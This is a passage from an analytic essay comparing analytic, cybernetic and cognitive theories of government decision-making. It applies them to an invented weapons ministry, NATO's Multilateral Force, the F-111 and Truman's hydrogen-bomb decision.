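Watching for earlier signals can help. Ashby pointed out that a mouse may run for its hole when the cat approaches, reacting to the threat instead of the injury. A ministry could likewise monitor near misses or failed stress tests as well as accidents. But somebody must first work out which events tend to come before the disaster. With an entirely new weapon, this requires the kind of forecast the cybernetic procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

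### Where the routines come from

A fair criticism of the theory is that it doesn't make clear where the routines come from. Crawford found it no clearer on this than the analytic approach is on where alternatives come from. Simon and March attributed the routines to the organisation, but that doesn't explain how the organisation came to have them. Steinbruner supposed that people in an unfamiliar situation choose their first responses at random, and that feedback then strengthens the ones that succeed.

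For a new bomb, ministries adapt the last bomb's safety procedures or ask engineers to design new ones. They are unlikely to find procedures by random search, although the homeostat shows that this can work. The engineers may well calculate, and in that case an analytic account explains how they wrote the routine and a cybernetic account explains why officials kept following it. The cybernetic account still matters if officials follow the routine in circumstances that its designers never considered.

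Conant and Ashby made it harder to separate calculation from routine. In a paper submitted in 1970, they presented a theorem that any regulator which is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. This means the regulator's structure matches the system's, so it contains a model of the system. An extremely good routine might therefore embody much knowledge about the world even if the people using it forecast nothing. The theorem does not cover mediocre or needlessly complicated routines, and ministries probably have some of those.

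### Whether a routine saves effort

A defender of the analytic approach can also reply that following a routine is itself rational, because working out the expected utility of every purchase would take more time and skilled people than an official has.

Before anyone knew the result of the stress test, a ministry that was otherwise going to deploy could expect to gain about 61 units by reading the report and acting on it. That gain surely outweighs the effort of reading one report. But if only one report in a hundred is this useful and officials cannot tell which one, the average gain from reading a report falls to about 0.6 units. Ignoring everything outside the routine could then be a reasonable policy, even though it leads to a terrible decision in this case.

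The objection that officials use routines to save effort has some force, but it implies that they should reconsider a routine when the stakes rise or when better information becomes easy to get. They need not calculate the ideal amount of effort, which would itself take effort, but they should take more care over a new weapon than a new lorry. If they put both through the same acceptance test and never discuss whether it is adequate for the weapon, saving effort is a poor explanation of what they did.

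## How the cognitive approach explains a choice

In the cybernetic account, the ministry deploys because no routine requires anyone to act on the stress-test report. Suppose instead that the minister reads the report and deploys anyway. She is convinced that the rival is about to deploy, and she concludes that the test equipment must have been faulty. The cognitive approach explains her choice by what she believed before the report arrived, how those beliefs supported one another, and which of them she would have had to give up to accept the result.

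### The principles of belief

Steinbruner drew on cognitive psychology for principles about how people hold beliefs. Crawford summarises these principles as inferential memory, consistency, contact with reality, simplicity and stability.

Inferential memory means people interpret a new fact by connecting it to what they already believe. If the minister hears that the rival has moved lorries to a missile base, she will probably connect the news with her belief that the rival is preparing to deploy, and may later remember it as evidence for that belief. Consistency is the pressure to make beliefs fit together, and simplicity is the pressure to keep them few and clear-cut. Stability is resistance to change, which is strongest in beliefs that many others depend on.

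People also need beliefs that match their surroundings well enough to act on. Someone who thinks a hot stove is cold will correct that belief on touching it. Under structural uncertainty, though, such correction comes slowly or not at all. The minister may wait years to find out whether she was right about the rival, and even a deployment by the rival might not confirm her belief, because the rival may have deployed in response to her.

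When information is poor, a cognitive decision-maker tends to settle on one outcome and treat it as certain, whereas an analytic decision-maker would spread the probability over several. The cognitive decision-maker does this because a single clear picture is simpler and more stable than a range of odds. In the extreme case, which Crawford calls "single-outcome calculation", the decision-maker has eliminated every alternative but one before making the choice. Officials can therefore be very confident about a new weapon even though they know little about it.

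The same pressures can lead a person to deny that two goals conflict. The minister knows she wants both safe crews and early deterrence. She may tell herself that early deployment is the best way to protect the crews, because it will prevent the war in which they would die. She then sees no trade-off to make. In the cybernetic ministry, by contrast, no one faces the conflict because different offices look after different goals.

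The political scientist Robert Jervis described a related habit in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Supporters of a nuclear test ban tended to believe that testing was medically dangerous, would not greatly improve weapons and caused international tension. Opponents tended to reject all three claims. Yet the medical effects of fallout have no bearing on whether a test improves a warhead. Some of this pattern could arise without bias, because people who accept all three claims have the most reason to support a ban. The pattern suggests bias when hardly anyone on either side admits that their favoured policy has a drawback.

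### How beliefs absorb contrary evidence

Steinbruner identified several ways people protect a belief from evidence against it. Crawford lists arguments from analogy, "inferences of transformation" (wishful thinking) and inferences of impossibility. In the ministry, an official arguing from analogy might say that the last missile also failed its early tests and turned out well. An official engaged in wishful thinking might say that engineers will fix any flaw once the weapon is in service. An official using an inference of impossibility might say that a two-year delay is impossible because the treasury would cancel the programme. Any of these claims could be true, but accepting them without checking is a problem because it lets officials avoid weighing the bad news.

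As an example of reasoning by analogy, Stein describes how President George H. W. Bush called Saddam Hussein another Hitler, paying little attention to the differences between the two men or between Iraq in 1990 and Germany in 1938. The comparison gave Bush a ready-made script for responding to the invasion of Kuwait.

People also defend their beliefs after events contradict them. Stein reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found seven such defences among political experts whose forecasts had failed. Some said that the conditions for the forecast had not been met, that an unexpected shock had intervened, or that they had almost been right. Others said that they were merely early, that politics is unpredictable, that they had made the right mistake, or that unlikely things sometimes happen. The experts who had been most confident, and so had the most to revise, were the most inclined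 to use these defences.

Beliefs sometimes change, but according to Stein, people usually give up the least central ones first and make exceptions before they reconsider anything fundamental. Contrary evidence is more likely to change a central belief if it arrives in a large batch than if it arrives bit by bit. Crawford cites Jervis's "inertia effect", in which new information has less and less impact as a decision gathers momentum.

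A historian can tell the cognitive and analytic approaches apart by checking whether the way evidence arrived affected the decision. Under Bayes' rule, ten small test failures justify the same final estimate whether a minister hears about them one at a time or reads about them together in one file. On the cognitive approach, she will probably explain away each failure if she hears about them one at a time, but may change her mind if she reads the file.

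### The minister and the failed test

The figures for the invented case show what the minister has to believe to deploy. If she dismisses the failed stress test completely, the risk of a serious flaw drops from 47 percent to the original 10 percent. Deploying is then worth 10, still less than the 36 for delay. If she is also certain that the rival will deploy first, the value of delay falls to −20, and deploying is better as long as the risk of a serious flaw is below about 13 percent.

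So she needs both beliefs to decide against delay. If she were certain about the rival but accepted the test result, she would delay, because 47 percent is far above 13. Her certainty about the rival makes the result very unwelcome, and she dismisses it by blaming the equipment.

A mild doubt about the test equipment would not justify going ahead. Suppose she had thought before the test that there was a 50 percent chance the equipment was broken, and that broken equipment fails every weapon. After the failed test, the risk of a flaw would be about 15 percent, and she should still delay. Going ahead would be justified only if she had put the chance of broken equipment at about 63 percent or more beforehand.

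She might have good reason to put it that high if the equipment had often failed. But the rival's plans don't affect whether a test rig works, so a historian should be suspicious if her doubts about the rig began when it produced an inconvenient result. The historian would want to know whether she had anyone inspect the rig and whether she would have accepted a passing result from it.

A rule requiring a halt after any failed stress test would stop the cybernetic ministry but might not stop this minister. She could grant an exemption on the grounds that the result was not a real failure.

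### Tracing a cognitive map

A cognitive map is a diagram of what a person thinks causes what. To draw one, researchers go through the person's speeches and papers, note each causal claim, and mark it with a plus if one thing increases another or a minus if it reduces it. Multiplying the signs along a path from a policy to an outcome shows whether the person expects the policy to increase or reduce that outcome through that path. A minister's map might contain two paths from deployment to national security.

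| Path | Links | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Deploying now increases time in service (+), which reduces the rival's readiness to attack (−), which reduces security (−) | + × − × − = + |
| Safety | Deploying now reduces time for testing (−), which reduces flaws in service (−), which reduce security (−) | − × − × − = − |

Suppose a report arrives that the rival has become more willing to attack. As Crawford describes the method, the analyst starts from the belief the report brings to mind and traces the map backwards to find a policy that affects it, here deploying now. The analyst then traces forwards from that policy to its outcomes and finds that the two paths disagree.

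In the mapping studies that Crawford reviews, the decision-maker resolves such a conflict by suppressing the path whose concepts are less central, meaning that fewer causal paths run through them. If the minister connects the rival's readiness to attack with the alliance, the budget and the arms talks in her speeches, but mentions flaws only once, she will drop the safety path. Only the positive path then remains, so deployment seems to her to have no disadvantage.

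The method cannot show how large an effect is. Crawford points out that a diplomatic protest and a Marine landing could receive the same sign. He also notes that the maps contain no feedback, which puzzled Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who helped develop them. That is a serious omission in an arms race, where one side's deployment may lead the other to deploy. Like the other two approaches, the maps do not explain how anyone thinks of a new alternative, since the analyst can trace only the policies already on them.

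### Misperceiving a rival

Jervis was particularly interested in beliefs about other governments. He argued that leaders tend to see a rival's actions as more planned and better coordinated than they are, and to exaggerate how much of what the rival does is a response to them. If two parts of the rival's army move equipment for unrelated reasons, the minister may see a single plan directed at her country. Steinbruner noted the same tendency in his preface to the second paperback edition of *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision*. He wrote that people still habitually attributed intentions even after computer models had shown how order can arise without a plan, and he did not expect the models to change this soon.

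A belief that a rival is hostile is especially hard to change. Stein reports that three years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, senior officials in Washington still argued that he was trying to lull the West while the Soviet Union recovered. If a government sees concessions as a trick and threats as proof of hostility, it will treat almost nothing the rival does as evidence against its belief.

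The minister can also make the opposite mistake. Jervis contrasted rivalries in which each side arms because it fears the other with those in which one side wants to expand and treats restraint as weakness. Firmness makes the first situation worse, and conciliation makes the second worse. The minister cannot determine from a theory of misperception which situation she is in, so she needs evidence about the rival.

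### Three patterns of thought

Steinbruner described three patterns of thought among officials and argued that a person's position in government makes one or another more likely.

In grooved thinking, an official sorts problems into a few familiar types, each with its usual response. This pattern suits people in the middle of a bureaucracy who must deal quickly with similar problems every week. A production manager who has handled fifty failed tests might class a new failure as a routine early fault and order the usual repairs. Grooved thinking comes closest to the cybernetic approach, but the official uses existing categories to judge whether a problem is familiar, and so can put an unprecedented danger in an old category.

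Uncommitted thinking is more typical of people at the top, who face many different problems and have little experience of most of them. They depend on advisers whose views are better worked out than their own, and may adopt one adviser's view and later another's. An uncommitted minister might back delay after meeting the safety director and deployment after meeting the generals. Her position changes with whom she has just met, even without new evidence, though an observer could mistake this for careful revision.

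Theoretical thinking means fitting everything into one general, usually abstract scheme. Steinbruner associated it with small groups of advisers and planners who see each other often, share a long-term goal and have few routine duties to distract them. He found it among the officials who championed the NATO nuclear force. A theoretical thinker in the ministry, convinced that only early deployment will hold the alliance together, would have an answer to the stress test before considering it closely.

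A person's position makes these patterns more likely but does not determine them. The minister who blames the test equipment thinks theoretically even though her post favours uncommitted thinking. Gorbachev's thinking was closer to what his post favours. In *Political learning by doing*, Stein (2009) calls him an uncommitted thinker and argues that the change in Soviet foreign policy after 1985 cannot be explained without considering how he understood the country's security problem. He had risen through regional party work and agriculture, so he probably had fewer settled beliefs about security than a career defence official.

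Tetlock's forecasting study offers some indirect support for the idea that theoretical thinkers resist evidence. In Stein's account, he divided experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and are more willing to admit mistakes. Foxes did better at short-term forecasts within their field, and hedgehogs making long-term forecasts did worst. Knowing more made hedgehogs better at defending themselves against evidence inconsistent with their views. But these experts were only making forecasts and did not have to base government decisions on them.

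### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis applied similar ideas to groups in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). Groupthink, as he defined it, occurs when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives realistically. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and pressure anyone who dissents. Some also shield the leader from unwelcome views.

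One of his main cases was the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, opposed the plan in private but said little in the decisive meetings, and later blamed himself for not saying more. Robert Kennedy had told him not to push the matter further because the president had made up his mind.

Groupthink is a social source of consistency in beliefs, in addition to the sources within a single mind. Several people in the invented ministry might privately doubt that the test equipment was broken. If none of them hears the others object, the group may be more confident than any member would be alone.

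Janis's evidence for groupthink is weaker than his description of it. He chose mostly notorious failures, and it is easy to find signs of bad discussion once everyone knows a decision ended badly. Agreement may also have causes other than groupthink, such as fear of the boss, an earlier bargain or strong evidence. Janis himself praised the way largely the same advisers handled the Cuban missile crisis after Kennedy had changed their procedures, so being close-knit is not enough to cause groupthink. Redd and Mintz review groupthink together with the opposite failure, polythink, in which members see a problem so differently that they struggle to agree on anything.

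To show that groupthink affected the ministry, a historian would need evidence that members kept relevant doubts to themselves for the sake of agreement, which a unanimous vote does not provide.

### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. People still weigh outcomes in this theory, but they count each one as a gain or a loss from a reference point, so the choice depends on how they see the situation. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman gave the value function this form:

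v(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain of *x*

v(−*x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88 for a loss of *x*

The exponent of 0.88 means each further unit gained or lost matters slightly less than the one before. The loss weight of 2.25 means a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. These figures are median estimates from 25 graduate students, so they illustrate the theory but do not apply to every minister.

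Suppose an official must choose between a certain loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The average loss is 50 either way. If the official gives the two chances equal weight, the scores are:

Certain loss: −2.25 × 50^0.88 ≈ −70

Gamble: 0.5 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) ≈ −65

The official takes the gamble because the exponent makes losing 100 less than twice as bad as losing 50. The loss weight multiplies both scores, so it doesn't affect this choice. It does matter when a gamble mixes gains and losses. An even chance of winning 200 or losing 100 gains 50 on average, but it scores about −12, so the official turns it down.

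Suppose the official has already written off the 100. The same choice now looks like a certain gain of 50 or an even chance of gaining 100. The certain gain scores about 31 and the gamble about 29, so the official takes the certain gain. The final results are the same in both versions, and only the reference point has changed.

Ministry officials might treat a sound weapon delivered on time as their reference point, so that any delay counts as a loss. As a rough exercise, the value function can be applied to the earlier utilities, although these already include how much the ministry minds each outcome. Before the stress test, deployment scores about −90 and delay about −86, so the two are nearly tied, whereas expected utility clearly favoured delay. After the failed test, deployment falls to about −421, while delay stays at about −86. The value function could therefore help to explain a decision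 to deploy before the test, but with these figures, explaining a decision to deploy afterwards requires another factor, such as the minister's belief about the equipment.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. People typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. They also give extra weight to certainty, which Crawford illustrates with Russian roulette. Most people would pay more to reduce the number of bullets from one to none than from four to three, although both changes cut the risk of death by the same amount.

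Breaking a gamble into stages can change a choice too. Crawford describes an experiment in which people chose between a 25 percent chance of winning 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of winning 4,000. Most chose the 4,000. The experimenters then offered the same odds in two stages. People had a 25 percent chance of reaching the second stage, and they had to choose beforehand whether they would then get a certain 3,000 or an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Most now chose the 3,000, apparently because it looked certain. A ministry that approves weapons in stages might make a similar mistake if it judged the last stage as though the weapon had already passed the earlier ones.

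### What would count against a cognitive explanation

Evidence of the minister's beliefs has to come from before her choice, as with values and feedback variables, because an analyst who inferred her beliefs from the choice could explain any choice. One way to collect it is the operational code, a set of questions that the political scientist Alexander George used to describe a leader's general beliefs. The questions cover, for example, whether politics is basically harmonious or a matter of conflict, what opponents are like, how predictable the future is and how much control a leader has over events. Crawford turned the answers into 24 scales and suggested that six of them might be enough to predict how someone decides.

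Speeches are a risky source for a minister's beliefs, because she may exaggerate the threat to win votes for the budget. Private notes and earlier decisions are better evidence. If they show that she thought the rival was years away from deploying, the cognitive explanation fails, even if her speeches were alarming.

Prospect theory has a similar weakness, since an analyst can often find a reference point that fits the choice. The analyst can say that the ministry saw delay as a loss if it deploys, or that it wanted to protect the safety of its present crews if it delays. To rule this out, the analyst needs evidence of the reference point from before the decision, such as a promised delivery date that officials kept mentioning. Stein reports good evidence that people prefer consistency and dislike losses, but an analyst cannot infer from these tendencies what a particular minister counted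 as a loss.

It may be reasonable to hold on to a belief despite contrary evidence. Jervis accepted that people have to interpret new facts using what they already know, and that scientists are often right to set aside a result that conflicts with a well-supported theory. Suppose the ministry's weapon is a small modification of one with an excellent record, and the engineers had good grounds to put the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 200. A failed stress test raises that chance to only about 4 percent, which is below the 7 percent at which delay becomes the better choice, so an analytic ministry would also deploy.

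More testing would distinguish between the two explanations. If the weapon failed a second test on different equipment, the risk would rise to about 24 percent, and a third independent failure would raise it to about 72 percent. The good record would justify deploying after the first failure but not after the second. If the minister then blamed the new equipment too, a historian would have much stronger grounds for a cognitive explanation.

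## Case histories of three weapons decisions

The invented ministry had an exact figure for every risk, but historians of real weapons programmes must use minutes, memoranda and recollections to work out what officials knew and wanted. They have studied three American decisions of the early Cold War in this way: a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, an aircraft intended for two armed services, and the hydrogen bomb.

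### The Multilateral Force

The NATO force in *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* was the Multilateral Force (MLF), a proposed fleet of surface ships carrying nuclear missiles. NATO allies would own the fleet jointly and sail it with mixed crews. American officials promoted it from 1960 to 1964. *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, described a proposal for about 200 Polaris missiles on 26 or more vessels, probably redesigned cargo ships.

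Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Europeans had reason to doubt that a president would fight a nuclear war on their behalf. *Present at the Undoing*, a Wilson Center study of Dutch cabinet minutes, adds that the United States worried its allies would respond by building their own nuclear weapons. Britain already had them, France tested one in 1960, and Washington feared that West Germany might follow, although West Germany had renounced producing them in 1954. Cumplido Muñoz's *La Fuerza Multilateral y la multiplicidad nuclear en la OTAN (1960-1965)* traces the original proposal to allied complaints about the American monopoly over Europe's nuclear defence.

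Washington therefore had two conflicting goals. It wanted to share control of nuclear weapons to reassure the allies, but it also wanted to limit the spread of these weapons, which meant leaving control in as few hands as possible. Giving West Germany control over their use would serve the first goal and damage the second. Betts (2025) notes that "sharing" may mean substantive or merely symbolic control, a question that has troubled NATO for seven decades and may now trouble South Korea. The main alternatives differed largely in how much of each kind of control they offered.

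| Alternative | What the allies would gain | Who could fire the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Leave matters as they were | A promise of American protection | The existing nuclear powers |
| Joint nuclear planning | Information and a say in the plans | The existing nuclear powers |
| National forces assigned to NATO | First call on British and American forces for NATO's commander | Their owners, who could withdraw them |
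| MLF with an American veto | Part-ownership and a place in the crews | Nobody without American consent |
| MLF without the veto | A real share in the decision to fire | The members together |
| Help with national forces | Weapons of their own | Each new nuclear power |

President Kennedy publicly endorsed the idea in May 1961, describing a force "truly multilateral in ownership and control", provided that the allies wanted it and first built up their conventional forces. By June 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk was making clear to Dutch foreign minister Joseph Luns that the president would keep the power to use the weapons. The Dutch prime minister had expected this months earlier and had supported the plan anyway for the sake of NATO's unity.

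Allied support for the MLF was limited. West Germany, Italy, Greece and Turkey joined a working group on it in 1963, but Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands only kept themselves informed, and France was hostile. The Dutch foreign ministry listed six advantages, all political, such as tying the United States more closely to Europe. The defence minister, Piet de Jong, called the force "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable". His ministry argued that the West already had more nuclear weapons than it could use, that the ships had serious technical faults, and that the money should go to conventional arms.

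The plan lasted four years despite having little support, partly because an ally could help keep it going without agreeing to it. In November 1963 the Dutch decided to join the talks, on the understanding that this did not commit them to joining the force. The following February they promised 20 to 25 men for an experimental mixed-crew ship. They never took a final position on membership because the plan was abandoned first.

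The Dutch also thought that the MLF was coming whatever they did. In 1963 the cabinet broadly agreed that some form of nuclear sharing was inevitable, and the prime minister thought it better to take part than to be left out. On 30 October 1964, De Jong still expected the Americans to push the MLF through. Seven weeks later, President Johnson stopped them from trying. The Dutch took part because Washington seemed determined, and Washington could in turn count their participation as a sign of support.

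The plan also had committed sponsors in the State Department. According to the department's *Selection and Editorial Policies*, State led policy on nuclear sharing, and Under Secretary George Ball drafted many of the papers and directed the special working group.

By late 1964 the MLF was dividing the allies. President de Gaulle of France was threatening to withdraw from the affairs of the European Economic Community, and the Dutch prime minister feared that the fleet would drive the French further away. Britain proposed a modified Atlantic Nuclear Force, arguably just to block the MLF. On 17 December Johnson signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), which forbade American officials to press for a binding agreement. He then leaked it to the *New York Times* so that the plan's supporters on his staff would have to comply. The MLF stayed on the formal agenda into 1966, but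 nothing came of it. Meanwhile, McNamara set up a committee of defence ministers that led to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which gave allies a part in planning without giving them ships or missiles.

Steinbruner examined the episode as a problem with two values. On an analytic account, the MLF with a veto was a compromise between them. Allies would forgo their own nuclear forces in return for part of a fleet they could not use without American consent. This account explains the design fairly well, including joint ownership, which would have stopped any one member from taking its ships home in a crisis. It can also explain why the plan ended, since the MLF was meant to unite the alliance and lost its purpose once it began to divide the members.

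The years in between are harder to explain with an analytic model. Kennedy had made allied interest a condition of the MLF, so each sign of reluctance should have lowered Washington's estimate of what the force would achieve. An analytic government might then have turned to joint planning, which cost much less. McNamara turned to it only in 1965, and the Nuclear Planning Group then developed with comparative ease.

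Steinbruner's cognitive account explains this delay by treating the MLF's champions as theoretical thinkers. They believed that a share in the fleet would satisfy the Germans and keep them from wanting a bomb, so they no longer saw a conflict between sharing nuclear weapons and limiting their spread. They could explain allied hesitation by saying that the Europeans were waiting for firm American leadership, so weak support became a reason to push harder. Probably only outright refusal by the allies would have changed their minds.

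The Dutch minutes suggest that the champions were partly right. At least one hesitant government waited for others to lead, and it moved closer while Washington looked resolute. But the champions missed or discounted the fact that a government can join talks and lend two dozen sailors without wanting the result.

Johnson is harder to classify. He let the supporters go ahead in the spring of 1964 and stopped them in December after other advisers had argued the opposite, which is how an uncommitted thinker behaves. But in his directive he said that any agreement should take Britain out of strategic deterrence, reduce the danger of a separate German nuclear venture, and promote collective defence over separate national forces. He also saw no need for agreement within three months and said that new evidence might change his mind. This suggests he was comparing outcomes. Circumstances had changed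 as well as advisers, with a new British government and a worsening quarrel in Europe, so his reversal alone doesn't show which approach describes him better.

The cybernetic approach explains least about the American side, where no routine required anyone to propose a fleet. It explains more about the Dutch, who repeatedly took the smallest step that would answer the latest American request without addressing the main question.

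### The F-111

The F-111 got much further than the MLF. Engineers built and flew it, so its history includes measurements that officials could accept or resist.

Early in 1961 the Air Force wanted a new strike aircraft and the Navy wanted a fighter to defend its carriers. The National Interest's *Turning Point* recounts that McNamara, within a month of his confirmation, ordered the two services to replace their separate fighter programmes with a joint one, the TFX, which became the F-111. He expected a single design to save about a billion dollars.

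The Air Force and the Navy wanted very different aircraft. The Air Force's had to cross an ocean without refuelling, use short airfields, and fly the last stretch to its target close to the ground at more than the speed of sound. Dense air at low altitude puts great strain on an airframe at that speed, so the aircraft had to be strong and slim and carry a lot of fuel. The Navy wanted an aircraft that could circle high above the fleet for hours with a large radar and long-range missiles. It also had to be short enough for a carrier's lifts and light enough for its deck. A wing that could swing forward for slow flight and back for fast flight only partly reconciled these needs, and its pivot added weight.

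McNamara could have let each service develop its own aircraft, or ordered different airframes with the same engines and electronics. He could also have made one service buy the other's finished aircraft, as he did successfully in the same period when the Air Force adopted the Navy's F-4 Phantom. So it was reasonable to want the services to share. The risk came from trying to meet two demanding sets of requirements with a single new aircraft that no one had yet flown.

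Both services told McNamara in August 1961 that one design could not do both jobs, but in September he ordered them to proceed. In November 1962 he chose General Dynamics to build the aircraft, although the military evaluators preferred Boeing's proposal. The two versions of the aircraft had more parts in common in General Dynamics' design than in Boeing's. The National Interest, in an opinion piece about a later joint fighter, calls Boeing's proposal superior and blames McNamara's "obsession with commonality". McNamara defended his choice by saying that Boeing had proposed riskier technology and unrealistic costs.

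The Navy version was far heavier than the Navy had specified. A long weight-reduction programme did not make it acceptable, and in 1968 Congress refused to fund production. The Navy instead got a different fighter, the F-14, which used the engines, radar and missile planned for its F-111, so the attempt to equip two services with one aircraft failed. The Air Force lost three of the first six F-111s it sent to Vietnam within weeks, but after repairs and improvements the aircraft became an effective bomber and served into the 1990s.

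The analytic approach supports trying a shared design, because saving a billion dollars was worth some loss of performance. It also offers a defense of McNamara's refusal to accept the services' objection, since each service nearly always objected to sharing. Suppose he had thought there was a 30 percent chance that a shared design was unworkable, and that the services would object nine times in ten even to a workable one. By Bayes' rule, their objection would have raised his estimate only to about 32 percent.

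The analytic account has trouble explaining how the aircraft's performance requirements were set. Someone needed to ask how much weight the low-level dash added, and whether a slightly shorter or slower dash would have saved the Navy version. But McNamara's systems analysts, who compared missile forces so carefully, did not review the requirements and had little part in his most famous procurement decision.

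Robert Coulam's *Illusions of Choice* (1977) applied Steinbruner's cybernetic and cognitive approaches to this history. Coulam argued that the organisations under senior officials had divided the problem into parts and were working to requirements that nobody treated as negotiable, so a secretary who decided on a joint aircraft controlled much less than he supposed. He used this explanation to challenge the belief that weapons programmes improve when senior officials make better choices.

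In the cybernetic account, the Air Force could protect its requirement for dash speed and the Navy its weight limit, and neither had any reason to relax its own requirement for the other's benefit. When the weight rose, engineers started a programme to reduce it but left in place the requirements that had caused the increase. From 1966 McNamara met regularly with the heads of the contractors to solve the aircraft's problems. These meetings are good evidence that he knew about the problems, and they fit the cybernetic prediction that decision-makers will respond to bad news by trying to repair a programme before they compare it with the alternatives.

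In the cognitive explanation, McNamara could stay confident in a common design however many objections he heard, if he attributed them all to service rivalry. This was a reasonable way to treat the protest of 1961, but not the later weight figures, because service rivalry could not change what the aircraft weighed. The longer he kept the joint design after those figures came in, the better the cognitive explanation looks. But by then the department had spent a great deal of money and a new Navy fighter would have taken years, so a secretary who weighed the options analytically might also have found it cheaper to repair the design. Coulam's explanation therefore seems stronger on why nobody traded the requirements against each other than on why McNamara persisted.

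Peter DeLeon (1977) reviewed Steinbruner's book for RAND in *The cybernetic paradigm and policy analysis* and evaluated how useful its theory was to policy analysts. The theory can't determine whether a joint aircraft is a good idea. An analyst can use it to predict that a recommendation to "balance speed against weight" will probably be lost if one office controls speed and another controls weight. The analyst might then advise giving one office authority over both, or flying a prototype before fixing either requirement. But an analyst could have given the same advice after an ordinary engineering study, so the F-111 does not establish that the theory is necessary.

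### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, sooner than most American officials had expected. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* places the alarm that followed alongside the shocks of the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and the fall of Peking to the Chinese communists. Some scientists and officials proposed responding with a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would draw much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. According to the New York Review of Books, the first recorded recommendation came from Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons.

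The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of leading scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. The committee reported on 30 October. It wanted more atomic bombs, including ones for the battlefield, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. Six of them said it should never be produced. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide", that building it would not deter the Soviets from doing the same, and that the existing atomic stockpile could answer a Soviet Super. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi made their opposition conditional. They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon, and argued that the United States could probably detect a violation because a hydrogen bomb would need a test.

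When President Truman had to decide about the weapon, nobody knew whether it would work, and no workable design existed. The committee gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Calculations during 1950 showed that the design it had in mind would fail, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one only in 1951.

Truman's alternatives included a crash programme, more research, a unilateral promise not to build, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted, and a review of military strategy before any commitment. Strauss and one other commissioner favoured the bomb, and three opposed an immediate programme. Truman asked for advice from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Lilienthal worried that the Super would hide how much the country already relied on nuclear weapons, and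 wanted the strategy review first. The three met Truman on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. By one participant's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said in that case there was no choice.

Truman's public statement was rather mild. *Fission or Fusion (2019)*, an essay on the decision, quotes his order that the Atomic Energy Commission "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. He set no production target, and he also told Acheson and Johnson to review American objectives and strategy.

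In "The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide Without Actually Choosing" (1961), Schilling argued that Truman picked a minimal course that closed off as few alternatives as possible. The order to continue work did not settle whether the United States would produce the bomb, what it would use it for, or whether it should depend less on nuclear weapons altogether. Supporters of the bomb got their research, and Lilienthal got a review but not the delay he wanted. Each side could accept the decision because it postponed the questions on which they disagreed most.

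Postponement left some alternatives more open than others. In early February Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviets and had attended early American discussions of the Super. In March, less than six weeks after his first decision, Truman approved urgent development and preparations for production. The United States tested a hydrogen device of about ten megatons in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb that drew some of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a more powerful two-stage bomb in November 1955.

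Defenders of the decision can reply to Schilling that Truman did make the choice that mattered. On their view, a Soviet monopoly on hydrogen bombs might have been disastrous, so even a modest chance of one justified going ahead. Hypothetical utilities show what this argument requires.

| | The Soviets refrain | The Soviets build |
|---|---|---|
| The United States refrains | 0 | −100 |
| The United States builds | −10 | −40 |

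With these figures, if American restraint would not affect the Soviets, the United States should build when the chance of a Soviet bomb is above about 14 percent. Fermi and Rabi hoped, however, that the Soviets might hold back if the United States did. If an American programme makes a Soviet one 90 percent likely, building has an expected utility of −37 and is the better choice only if the Soviets would be more than 37 percent likely to build despite American restraint.

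The committee's other objection concerns the −100. If American atomic bombs could have deterred a Soviet Super, a Soviet monopoly would have been much less dangerous. With a payoff of −45 instead of −100, building makes sense only if the Soviets were more than 82 percent likely to go ahead anyway. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, later defended something like this position in *The Advisors* (1976), arguing that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up before it was in serious danger.

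Historians now know that Soviet physicists had been working on fusion designs since before the American debate began, so an American pledge may well have made little difference. This supports Truman's choice, but he did not have the information in January 1950. It is therefore better evidence that he chose correctly than that he analysed the decision well.

The analytic approach can even explain the minimal order. When nobody knows whether a weapon will work, research can help officials find out before paying for production. An official using this approach would have said which results would lead to production and which would end the work. Truman's approval of production planning in March fits less well, because the design was still in doubt. The arrest of Fuchs was a reason to hurry, but it did not make the weapon more likely to work.

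There is some support for a cognitive explanation. "No choice" is a strong phrase for a decision that eight scientific advisers had opposed, and it resembles the inferences of impossibility that people use to avoid a trade-off. The opponents' beliefs were also conveniently consistent, since they held that the bomb was immoral and unnecessary and that it would not deter the Soviets. Yet they admitted that it would probably work, which weakened their case considerably. People who only wanted their beliefs to agree would have been tempted to call the bomb impossible.

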